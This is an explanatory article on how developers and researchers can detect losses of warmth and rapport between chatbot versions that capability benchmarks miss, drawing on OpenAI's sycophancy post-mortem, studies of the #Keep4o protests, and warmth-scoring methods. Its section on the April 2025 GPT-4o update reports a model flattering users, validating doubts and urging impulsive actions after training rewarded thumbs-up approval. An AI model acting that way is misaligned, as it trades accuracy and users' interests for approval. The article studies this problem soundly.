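# Measuring losses of warmth and rapport between chatbot versions that capability benchmarks miss

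## What are warmth and rapport in a chatbot, and why do capability benchmarks miss their loss?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which their developers replace or adjust several times a year. Before a release, developers run capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics, coding or factual questions, scored for correct answers. Those scores can hold steady or rise even when daily users find the new version colder, more flattering or less familiar. Research on this problem draws on social psychology, which has long studied warmth and rapport between people, and on the much newer practice of evaluating language models.

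Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her mother died on Tuesday, that she can't think straight, and that the funeral home wants 40% of a $6,500 bill by Friday. She asks how much that is. One version of the model replies, "40% of $6,500 is $2,600." Another replies, "I'm so sorry about your mother. The deposit is $2,600, which is 40% of $6,500. If the funeral home sends more figures this week, paste them here and we can go through them together." A benchmark that checks only the arithmetic would score both replies as correct. Many people in her position would prefer the second, though some would want only the number.

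GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of math word problems, contains questions of about this difficulty. Its scoring step extracts the final number from a reply and gives a score of 1 if the number matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Two replies with the same final number therefore get the same score, whatever the rest of the reply says. Adding questions does not help, because the average score still depends only on the extracted numbers. The benchmark version of the question would also leave out the mother's death, so a model would have no reason to express warmth.

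Capability benchmarks can miss a change in warmth that people notice. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to write more warmly. Human raters noticed the difference, but scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, barely changed, except that one small model scored lower on MMLU. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also described tone, relevance and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks".

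### Warmth, rapport and perceived empathy

The usual definition of warmth comes from the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory of how people judge individuals and groups. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, a 2007 review by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, argues that people want to know whether a stranger means them well and whether the stranger can act on that intention. The first dimension, warmth, includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness. The second, competence, includes intelligence and skill. In one line of research covered by the review, the two dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour. People also tend to judge warmth first and give it more weight. Capability benchmarks measure something close to competence but don't measure warmth.

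Fiske and colleagues write that people can keep a reputation for competence after a few blunders but can lose a reputation for warmth through a single mean act, because observers attribute kindness to good manners and meanness to character. If people judge chatbots the same way, an average over thousands of replies will understate the damage done by a few cold ones.

Ibrahim and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, with signals of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. This definition is about the reader's impression, so using it doesn't require deciding whether the model intends anything. The preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes instructions for making a reply warmer: express empathy specific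 to the person's situation, acknowledge feelings, offer reassurance, use contractions and an inclusive "we", and write as if to a trusted friend. The longer reply to the bereaved woman follows several of these instructions.

People's trust in software can depend on how warm it seems. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, tested this with a trust game. Each of 400 US residents received ten tokens and chose how many to send to another player, who would get triple the amount and could return some of it. The researchers described the other player as a human or an AI agent, as skilled or unskilled, and as either warm (a partner who "wants what's best for you") or cold (an opponent out for their own good). Warm players got about 6.3 tokens whether human or AI, while cold humans got 4.85 and cold AI agents got 3.47. The experiment varied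 the other player's stated intention, not their tone of voice, so it links perceived intent to trust but doesn't establish that a curt reply would have the same effect.

Rapport is a quality of the exchange and not of one reply. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, hold that it "exists only in interaction between individuals" and give it three components:

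- **Attention:** each party focuses on what the other is saying or doing.
- **Positivity:** the parties feel friendliness and care towards each other.
- **Coordination:** the exchange runs smoothly and predictably, with few misunderstandings.

An interaction can be high in one component of rapport and low in another. Old friends in a heated argument show plenty of coordination but little positivity, while people eagerly competing to tell a newcomer a funny story show plenty of positivity but little coordination. Later work on robots also separates warmth from coordination. The questionnaire used in *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026) groups its items under two factors, one for interpersonal warmth and one for attention and coordination together, so it treats warmth as only part of rapport.

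Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also proposed that the weights shift as a relationship develops. Strangers look mainly for friendliness and attention, and forgive some awkwardness, while people who know each other expect the conversation to run smoothly. The proposal was about human relationships, but it suggests why an update might upset regular users even if it pleases new ones. A long-time user may have learned that "tighten this" gets a light edit. If the new version responds with a full rewrite, that coordination is lost, even though the reply may be just as friendly, and scoring replies one at a time will not detect the loss.

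Perceived empathy is how understood and cared for a person feels, or judges someone else to be, whether a human or a machine wrote the reply. Standard empathy questionnaires ask empathisers to describe themselves, and Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENSE-7* that nobody can meaningfully give one to a model. They instead had 109 information workers rate their own conversations with language models, 695 in total, on seven dimensions, including whether the model understood their feelings, followed their reasoning and remembered what they had said earlier. People can feel understood by a chatbot without believing it has an inner life. Those interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) valued being understood and helped by chatbots but doubted that the systems cared about them. Some counted advice that challenged their views as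 part of the help.

### The text, the feeling and the effect over time

Researchers measure these qualities at different points, from the chatbot's text to the user's feelings, and a result at one point does not necessarily hold at the next. The text is the easiest to measure because software can count its apologies, contractions and questions. The user's feelings are harder to measure. Suh and colleagues had a language model read conversations and predict each user's rating on a five-level scale. It picked the right level a little under half the time, which is well above chance, but participants' explanations often relied on expectations that appear nowhere in the conversation. The researchers also found that a single poor turn was associated with a much lower rating for the whole conversation, which fits the asymmetry in human judgments of warmth.

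A chatbot version could read as warm and feel pleasant on the first day without doing its users any lasting good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a broader quality than warmth that also covers self-disclosure and claims of lived experience. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and four weeks of use brought no discernible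 benefit to psychosocial health.

### How a chatbot changes after release

The fullest public account of the process is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers start from a base model that has learned from raw text, and an update usually means new post-training, the stage that shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies that people or existing models have written.
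2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, and several reward signals rate them. The signals cover matters such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply.
3. Training then makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The trained chatbot's behavior depends on which reward signals the developer includes and how heavily each is weighted. In simplified form, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is one signal's rating and each w is its weight. Suppose a team starts with one signal and adds a second at a quarter of its weight. The first signal's share of the total weight falls from 100% to 80%, although its own weight hasn't changed. If that signal was limiting flattery, the chatbot may now flatter more. Changing the weights can also reduce warmth. A stronger reward for brief, correct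 answers could remove the sentence of condolence, because it makes the answer longer but no more correct.

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into one model. In its early assessment of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, it said that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made the model flatter users.

Tone can also shift while the model stays the same. A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer places before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, partly to encourage behaviour such as discussing topics factually and objectively, and the company updates it periodically. An instruction like that, written for political questions, might also make a reply to someone in mourning colder. Anthropic's updates do not apply to its programming interface,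 so a benchmark run there does not test what app users see. Developers also use system prompts to change tone deliberately, as OpenAI did in January 2026 when it updated one to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational.

Routing is the other way to change a chatbot without retraining the model that writes the replies. A router is a component that decides which of several models answers a message. The one described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) learns continuously from signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. As it learns, it may send the same message to a different model with a different manner. In a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), ChatGPT's head Nick Turley explained that the system may switch models mid-chat, one message at a time, when a conversation turns sensitive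 or emotional. The switch is meant to provide extra care, but the chatbot's voice could change just when the bereaved woman mentions her mother.

OpenAI has since tried to narrow these differences. Its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) set the aim that asking for more thought should not feel like switching to a different model with its own style. In September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers from quick answers to longer reasoning, but kept automatic switches for safety purposes.

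### When a change counts as a tone regression

Programmers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. A tone regression is an unintended worsening of tone or relational quality from one version to the next. To find one, a tester compares the new version with a baseline, normally the version already in use. The tester gives both versions the same conversations under the same settings, scores the replies on some measure W, and takes the difference in averages, D = W(new) − W(baseline). Because a model can word its reply differently on every run, the baseline's average score will also vary a little between runs. This variation is the noise floor. If two runs of the baseline differ by 0.1 on a warmth scale, a drop of 0.1 in the new version is not evidence of a regression.

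The measure W often comes from an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' replies by following written instructions. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026), for example, uses a judge that rates warmth from 0 to 3 and separately flags replies in which the assistant accepts a role such as therapist or friend. The researchers checked the judge's warmth scores against ratings from two people.

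The main alternative is the pairwise preference, a judgment of which of two replies to the same prompt is better. A win rate is the share of these judgments that favor one model. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that expert evaluators preferred o3-mini's answers to o1-mini's 56% of the time. A win rate alone doesn't show why evaluators preferred a reply. Someone might choose the flat $2,600 reply because they like short answers or because they dislike condolences from software.

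Neither instrument shows which direction is worse. Suppose the woman adds that her brother has refused to share the bill and she plans never to speak to him again. A version that has become colder might give her only the number of a grief line. A version that has become more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, might congratulate her on cutting him off. On a scale where more warmth is always better, the second reply could score as an improvement. Kirk and colleagues found that people liked moderately relationship-seeking models best, which is a reason to set both a minimum and a maximum for warmth.

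The choice of baseline matters too. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and ratings of relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one could accept every small increase and miss the total change.

Whether a change counts as "worsening" depends on the standard used. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone", less than three weeks after making it more conversational. The company considered this an improvement, and because the change was deliberate, it falls outside the definition of a tone regression. A user who had liked the January version could still have felt it as a loss. Testers have to say beforehand whether they will judge replies by the user's opinion in the moment, the same user's opinion a month later, or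 the developer's written policy, because these standards can lead to different ratings of the same reply.

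## Which model updates changed the tone, and how were the changes noticed?

The fullest public record of tone changes concerns ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and over the next year released five major updates focused on its personality and helpfulness. The company often had trouble describing what an update had changed. In August 2024 it announced a version that ChatGPT users tended to prefer, but said that finding ways to benchmark and explain such differences was "an ongoing area of research in itself". In January 2025 it told users to expect more emoji. In March it listed some "fuzzy" improvements that early testers had reported, such as a better grasp of what people meant, and wondered whether users would notice them too.

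### The flattering update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o reached all users on 25 April 2025. In the release notes, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. But the new version also flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to the post-mortem that OpenAI published on 2 May.

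The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

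OpenAI's review process at the time had four kinds of check:

1. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed datasets, with no users involved. They covered mathematics and coding, but also chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
2. In spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk with the new version at length and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, but they also rely on taste.
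3. Safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and also covered answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health.
4. In small A/B tests, a limited number of users get the new version. OpenAI compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those for the current version.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet incorporated that research into the launch process.

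The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions should outweigh good scores and satisfied users. It launched the update and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked because training had rewarded the model for replies that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-ups. A good result therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked. If flattery earns approval, it can raise both the reward and the test score, and nobody could detect it from either number. An independent check would have measured something the training did not reward, such as whether the model still disagreed with users who were wrong.

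OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. It changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. The post-mortem doesn't separate the role of internal data in the discovery from that of user complaints.

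OpenAI promised to treat personality as a possible reason to block a launch, alongside hallucination, deception and reliability, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates. It had not drawn attention to the April update because it expected users to find the change minor.

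The post-mortem describes one occasion when the testers' unease was justified, but not how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can judge how much weight a vague objection deserves. If testers find half of all new versions slightly odd, a rule that lets them block launches would stop many harmless updates, but their objections deserve much more weight if they rarely object. OpenAI also conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything, and that real-world use would still help it find problems such as changes in tone.

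OpenAI caught a different problem in June 2025 through telemetry, the data a service collects automatically as people use it. It withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The update was supposed to improve the length of replies. Monitoring worked because the fault affected something OpenAI was already counting. A loss of warmth, such as a missing condolence in a reply about a funeral bill, would not normally trigger a content flag.

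### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, and GPT-4o disappeared for most users. In its launch post, OpenAI called GPT-5 its most capable writing collaborator and its best model for health questions. GPT-5 scored significantly higher than any previous OpenAI model on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions.

Many of the complaints that followed were about the new model's manner. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes users who found GPT-5 less creative and less attentive to their emotions. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Thousands of people posted petitions, testimonials and protests within hours of the switch. Within days Altman acknowledged the complaints and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying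 users. OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5 to make it warmer.

This time the public noticed the change, and the complaint was the opposite of April's. It is harder to say whether this change was a tone regression, because OpenAI had intended part of it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that in late August OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A reply that encourages less reliance might also seem colder. But OpenAI also decided to make GPT-5 warmer, which suggests that it had not wanted all of the coldness users reported.

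GPT-4o stayed available for another six months, but its users remained suspicious of changes. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it automatically switched models in sensitive conversations, even for people who had picked GPT-4o. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, posting as "roon", wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. By Wu's count, the model had been in ChatGPT for 641 days and had been the default for 451 of them. On 17 February OpenAI removed *chatgpt-4o-latest*, which gave programmers the same updated model as ChatGPT. As of August 2026, the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI still offered to programmers dated from November 2024, so researchers who want to compare GPT-5 with the GPT-4o people used in August 2025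 have to rely on replies saved at the time.

### What people wrote about losing GPT-4o

Lai collected the public English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all of them and marked each for ten themes, such as treating the model as a companion or relying on it to get work done. They found relational attachment in 402 posts, practical dependence in 192 and both in 93. But 871 posts, well over half, fitted none of the ten themes.

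The two readers agreed on about 95% of their decisions, but much of that agreement came from leaving rare themes unmarked. Their average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was about 0.51. Lai argues that kappa understates agreement when a theme is very rare and prefers another measure, on which the readers averaged 0.93. Attachment was probably about twice as common as practical dependence, but the exact counts are less certain.

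People who depended on GPT-4o for work had often spent a long time learning its quirks, refining their prompts and building routines around its output. One described it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". These users had lost what Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal call coordination. Another user compared switching models to meeting a new person.

Other posts did complain about a lack of warmth. One user said GPT-5 ignored users' emotions and deflected blame. They didn't care whether it was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". This user was judging warmth separately from competence.

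Loss of choice was a separate grievance. Lai used software to search the posts for phrases about lost choice and for language about rights, such as consent and having a say. Of the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the 1,410 posts with little or no language about lost choice. Expressions of grief and attachment were about equally common in the two groups, at 13% and 14%. Lai acknowledges that 31 posts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Those users might have protested even if GPT-5 had been as warm as GPT-4o.

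Reactions differed greatly by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Attachment was the main subject of 58 of the Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the English ones (38%). The English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of OpenAI. Complaints about performance were rare, with five in English and one in Japanese.

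Naito attributes the gap to culture, particularly a greater emphasis on relationships in how Japanese people see themselves. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as differences between the groups of people who use X in each country. The coding may also have widened the gap. Naito and a language model each sorted the 150 posts and disagreed on 27, and Naito made the final decision. The rules assigned ambiguous posts to the category with the "stronger emotional nuance", and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. This could explain some of the 40-point difference, but probably not all of it.

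The largest study covers the whole life of the protest up to March 2026. Wu gathered 61,846 original posts with the #Keep4o hashtag, in 38 languages and from 6,270 accounts, and had GPT-4o mini classify them. About 57,400 had enough text to analyse, and 22,879 of those gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count towards two reasons:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
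|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 37% |
| Interaction style and response quality | 31% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11% |

Tone belongs mainly in the second row, but it's hard to isolate. Only 11% of the posts that praised GPT-4o's interaction style or response quality gave no other reason, while 42% also mentioned trust or the relationship. Users may describe the loss of a familiar companion as a change in style, or vice versa.

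Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained, and 21% objected to changes in how ChatGPT behaved, such as switching between models, new safety mechanisms and altered settings. The service could still show the same model name after these changes. Wu regards reports like these as useful evidence because users know how a model behaves in their own work and conversations, and general benchmarks and internal evaluations often miss this behavior.

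Wu's percentages are provisional. So far, one person and five language models have independently re-sorted a sample of 200 posts by reason. The person's agreement with the majority of the models (kappa) ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six reasons in the table. The classification of demands has not yet had the same test.

The three studies give no stable estimate of how much of the protest was about attachment. The share is 27% of the posts in Lai's data, and 38% of the English posts and 78% of the Japanese posts in Naito's. In Wu's data, it is 37% of the posts that gave a reason, but only 15% of all posts with enough text to analyse. The studies define attachment differently, cover different periods and calculate their percentages from different totals.

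A more serious limitation is that the posts came from a self-selected group. People who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had little reason to post under a hashtag that called for keeping GPT-4o. Even a larger collection of these posts can't be used to estimate what share of ChatGPT's users felt a loss. A few people also wrote many of the posts. In Lai's collection, the ten most active accounts produced 28% of the posts, and one account could contribute as many as 79. People in Wu's collection averaged almost ten posts each. People also write social media posts for an audience, so they may exaggerate their grief or anger, or play it down with jokes.

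The number of posts also doesn't track the size of a change in tone. The busiest period in Wu's data came around February 2026, when GPT-4o was retired and users lost access to it altogether. That peak reflects the reaction to losing GPT-4o, whose users had by then had months to organise. Finding out whether GPT-5's replies were colder would require comparing them with GPT-4o's. The posts can still help testers decide what to compare. If users say that a new version ignores their emotions, a tester can write prompts in which people mention how they feel and check how each version responds.

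### The changes of 2026

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI announced seven changes to the style of its Instant models, which handle quick everyday conversations in ChatGPT. Its release notes cover most of them. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of that model's May launch, OpenAI promised "a more natural conversational tone", and 9to5Mac reported that the model would also use fewer gratuitous emoji.

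| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural tone, fewer emoji |
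| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
| 24 June | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better at finding the user's goal and adapting to objections |

Some of these entries reverse earlier ones. OpenAI presented extra emoji as a feature in January 2025 and fewer emoji as an improvement sixteen months later. Other entries correct habits that had irritated users. OpenAI said that the 3 March update directly reflected user feedback, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one aim of the update was to make ChatGPT feel less "cringe". The release notes for the updates of 16 March, 28 May and 24 June describe the new style but not the evidence that prompted it, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI was responding to complaints, its testers or usage data.

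Frequent updates make complaints harder to interpret. With an update every three or four weeks on average, a user who writes only that ChatGPT "has got colder this month" could mean either of two versions. In August 2025, Naito collected posts for only 48 hours because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without giving users a way to identify the exact version, so later posts might have described a different model.

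Android Authority reported that OpenAI summed up the June update on X by calling GPT-5.5 Instant "more fun to talk to". OpenAI's fuller description is mostly about coordination. The model was supposed to carry context better from one message to the next, follow requests with several requirements, and adapt when a user clarified something or objected, where it had previously tended to repeat itself. This last change would make the model sycophantic if it adapted to every objection rather than only to fair ones, and a user who has just won an argument may enjoy both behaviors equally.

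In August, users noticed ChatGPT swearing unexpectedly, a change that OpenAI's release notes for that month don't mention. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, published on 20 August, describes a chat about an anime series in which ChatGPT used the f-word to stress how awful a character's actions were. The journalist Graham Barlow had written nothing stronger than "God damn" in the chat. His colleagues had noticed similar language, and a quick search found two Reddit threads about it. Two weeks before the article appeared, OpenAI had updated GPT-5.6 with what it described as more reliable facts and more focused answers. The timing makes the update a possible cause, but a handful of reports can't confirm it. They also can't establish how common the swearing was, since people are much more likely to post about a chatbot that swears than about one that doesn't.

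Swearing is also hard to score on a warmth scale. Between friends, a well-timed swear word can signal closeness, and Barlow's conversation was casual. The same word in a reply to the woman with the funeral bill would be jarring. A tester could detect a rise in swearing by counting swear words across thousands of replies, but would have to read the conversations to judge whether the words suited them.

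Later in the year, OpenAI made two opposite mistakes with how often ChatGPT used people's names. In September, some users complained that it had started addressing them by name at the beginning of nearly every reply, and the company told its model to use names less often. After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, one user reported that ChatGPT had not used their name in six conversations, although it knew the name and the user's preferences. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) describes similar reports on Reddit, including one from a person whom the chatbot called by generic pet names even though it remembered the right nickname.

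When some users asked ChatGPT for an explanation, it replied that it had instructions to avoid their names unless they asked. Chatbots' descriptions of their own instructions are unreliable, but OpenAI's account was similar. Justin Bleuel of OpenAI wrote on X that the company had asked "the previous model" to use names less often and had "overcorrected". He thanked the user who had reported the six conversations and said a fix was coming. Keverenge reported on 8 December that the fix had begun to reach users.

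The wording of that admission suggests that such errors may arise when an instruction that suits one model is too strong for its successor, particularly if the new model follows instructions more strictly. OpenAI has not confirmed that this happened, but a developer could check for it by retesting old instructions whenever the underlying model changes.

Name use is much easier to measure than warmth. A short program could compare the share of replies containing the user's name in the old and new versions. The test would have to run over several conversations, using accounts where the user's name is already available to ChatGPT.

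## Can software score the warmth of a conversation?

A program can count how often a chatbot uses people's names, exclamation marks, emojis, contractions, the word "sorry" and the pronouns "you" and "we". A tester divides each count by the number of words and compares the old version's rates with the new one's. Counting takes little computing power, gives the same result for the same text, and shows exactly which habit changed.

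Counting these markers works less well as a measure of warmth. Of the two replies to the woman with the funeral bill, the flat one contains none of them. The kinder one contains a "sorry", a contraction, a "your" and a "we". Neither contains exclamation marks or emojis, so a tester who counted only those would find no difference. Suppose a third version replies, "Great question! We've got this! Your deposit is $2,600! 🎉" It has more of almost every marker per word than the kind reply, and most people in mourning would find it appalling.

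The same marker can also mean different things. "We can go through them together" is friendly, while "we are unable to help with that request" is not. A program that simply counts "we" scores both the same, so, as with swearing, someone still has to read the replies.

### The words of a friend or of a stranger

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, introduced a measure that doesn't depend on a list of markers. Their SocioT scores compare how likely a text is as the words of different speakers. For warmth, the warm speakers are a friend, a lover, a mentor and an idol, and the cold ones are a stranger, an enemy, an examiner and a dictator. GPT-2, an early language model, supplies the probabilities. The warmth score of a text s is

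T(s) = log [P₊(s) / P₋(s)]

P₊(s) is the sum of the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to "The friend said" followed by s, "The lover said" followed by s, and so on for the warm speakers. P₋(s) is the same sum for the cold speakers. Cheng and colleagues average each sum over 100 runs and use only the first 300 characters of the text.

Suppose the warm openings give "I'm so sorry about your mother" a total probability of 6 in a trillion, and the cold openings give it 4 in a trillion. The ratio is 1.5, and the text's score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.41, which counts as warm. If the ratio for "40% of $6,500 is $2,600" were 0.8, its score would be about −0.22.

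To check the scores against human judgment, Cheng and colleagues had four students label 120 texts as warm or cold, half of them model replies and half from the web. The students agreed with one another moderately well, and the texts that most of them called warm had clearly higher scores on average. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the students already knew the project. The researchers also ran a word-counting program on high- and low-scoring texts. The warm-scoring texts had more personal pronouns and positive words, and the cold-scoring texts had more articles, long words and long sentences.

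The score partly reflects a text's topic as well as its warmth. One high-scoring text was "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?", which is about friendship but isn't especially warm. A low-scoring one was a plain statement about an election's voting system. Giving both versions of a chatbot the same prompts removes much of this problem, unless the new version tends to steer conversations towards different subjects.

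A reply's length may also distort its warmth score. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, wrote eight short replies and scored them for warmth with SocioT. "OK." scored 0.153 and "Just OK." scored 0.187, the highest of the eight. The longest reply, which expressed sympathy and offered to listen, scored lowest, at 0.091. The researchers suggest that for short texts without context, the score may depend more on length than on empathetic wording. If so, a new chatbot version could score higher for warmth even though its replies had become curter.

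### Scoring by rubric

Neither word counts nor SocioT uses the user's message, so both would give the reply with the party emoji the same score whether the woman was planning a funeral or a birthday. An LLM judge can read the whole exchange and score the reply against written criteria (a rubric).

One widely used rubric is EPITOME, which draws on a coding scheme for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling. It divides empathy into three elements and rates each as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2):

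- **Emotional reactions:** the reply expresses warmth, compassion or concern. "I'm so sorry about your mother" is an example.
- **Interpretations:** the reply communicates an understanding of what the person is going through, as in "Having to find $2,600 so soon after losing her must feel impossible."
- **Explorations:** the reply tries to learn more about the person's experiences and feelings, as in "How have the last few days been?"

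Emotional reactions come closest to warmth as defined here, so a tester checking for lost warmth should report that score separately. Adding up all three scores could hide the loss, because a version that stopped offering condolences but started asking more questions might keep the same total. Replies that sound like a counsellor's also tend to get higher totals, though the woman with the funeral bill may not want to discuss her feelings before she gets the number she asked for.

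Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested how consistently people and models apply EPITOME and three similar rubrics. Three experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and three language models answered the rubrics' 21 questions about 200 text conversations in which one side shared a problem and a person offered support. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

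The median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts' median rating. The model agreed with the experts much more than the crowdworkers did. This doesn't show that the model was better than an expert, because the median of three ratings is steadier than one person's rating and easier to agree with.

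Agreement varied a great deal between questions, including those in EPITOME:

| EPITOME element | Agreement between experts | Agreement between model and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and least about whether a reply showed understanding. When experts disagree this much, a change in the judge's score is hard to interpret, even if the judge is consistent.

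The question about emotional reactions was also the only one of the 21 on which crowdworkers agreed with experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. The crowdworkers for that rubric had an hour of training, so people may not need much expertise to notice an expression of warmth.

The model did worst at recognising replies that dismissed someone's emotions. Experts agreed with one another moderately well about these replies (median kappa 0.49), but the model agreed with the experts much less (0.17). One such reply began "Yea, we all wish things were different", which experts considered dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. A tester who relied on this model could miss some of a new version's coldest replies.

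Experts may also be the wrong standard. In one of the four datasets, the people who had asked for support rated how well the replies supported them. On six of nine questions, crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than experts' ratings were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and support seekers may both have been generous, since crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Still, a developer can't assume that a judge trained or prompted to agree with experts will measure whether users feel cared for.

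### Biases in judges

Features of a reply or a test other than warmth can change a judge's verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest that verbosity, fluency, politeness or structure may sway a general-purpose judge when two replies differ only slightly in empathy. The order of the replies can matter too. RP-Bench, a hobby project that tests role-play, ran 168 comparisons twice, swapping the two replies the second time, and the judge's choice changed in 64% of them. This was an informal test of fiction writing, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs elsewhere, but running every comparison in both orders is an easy precaution.

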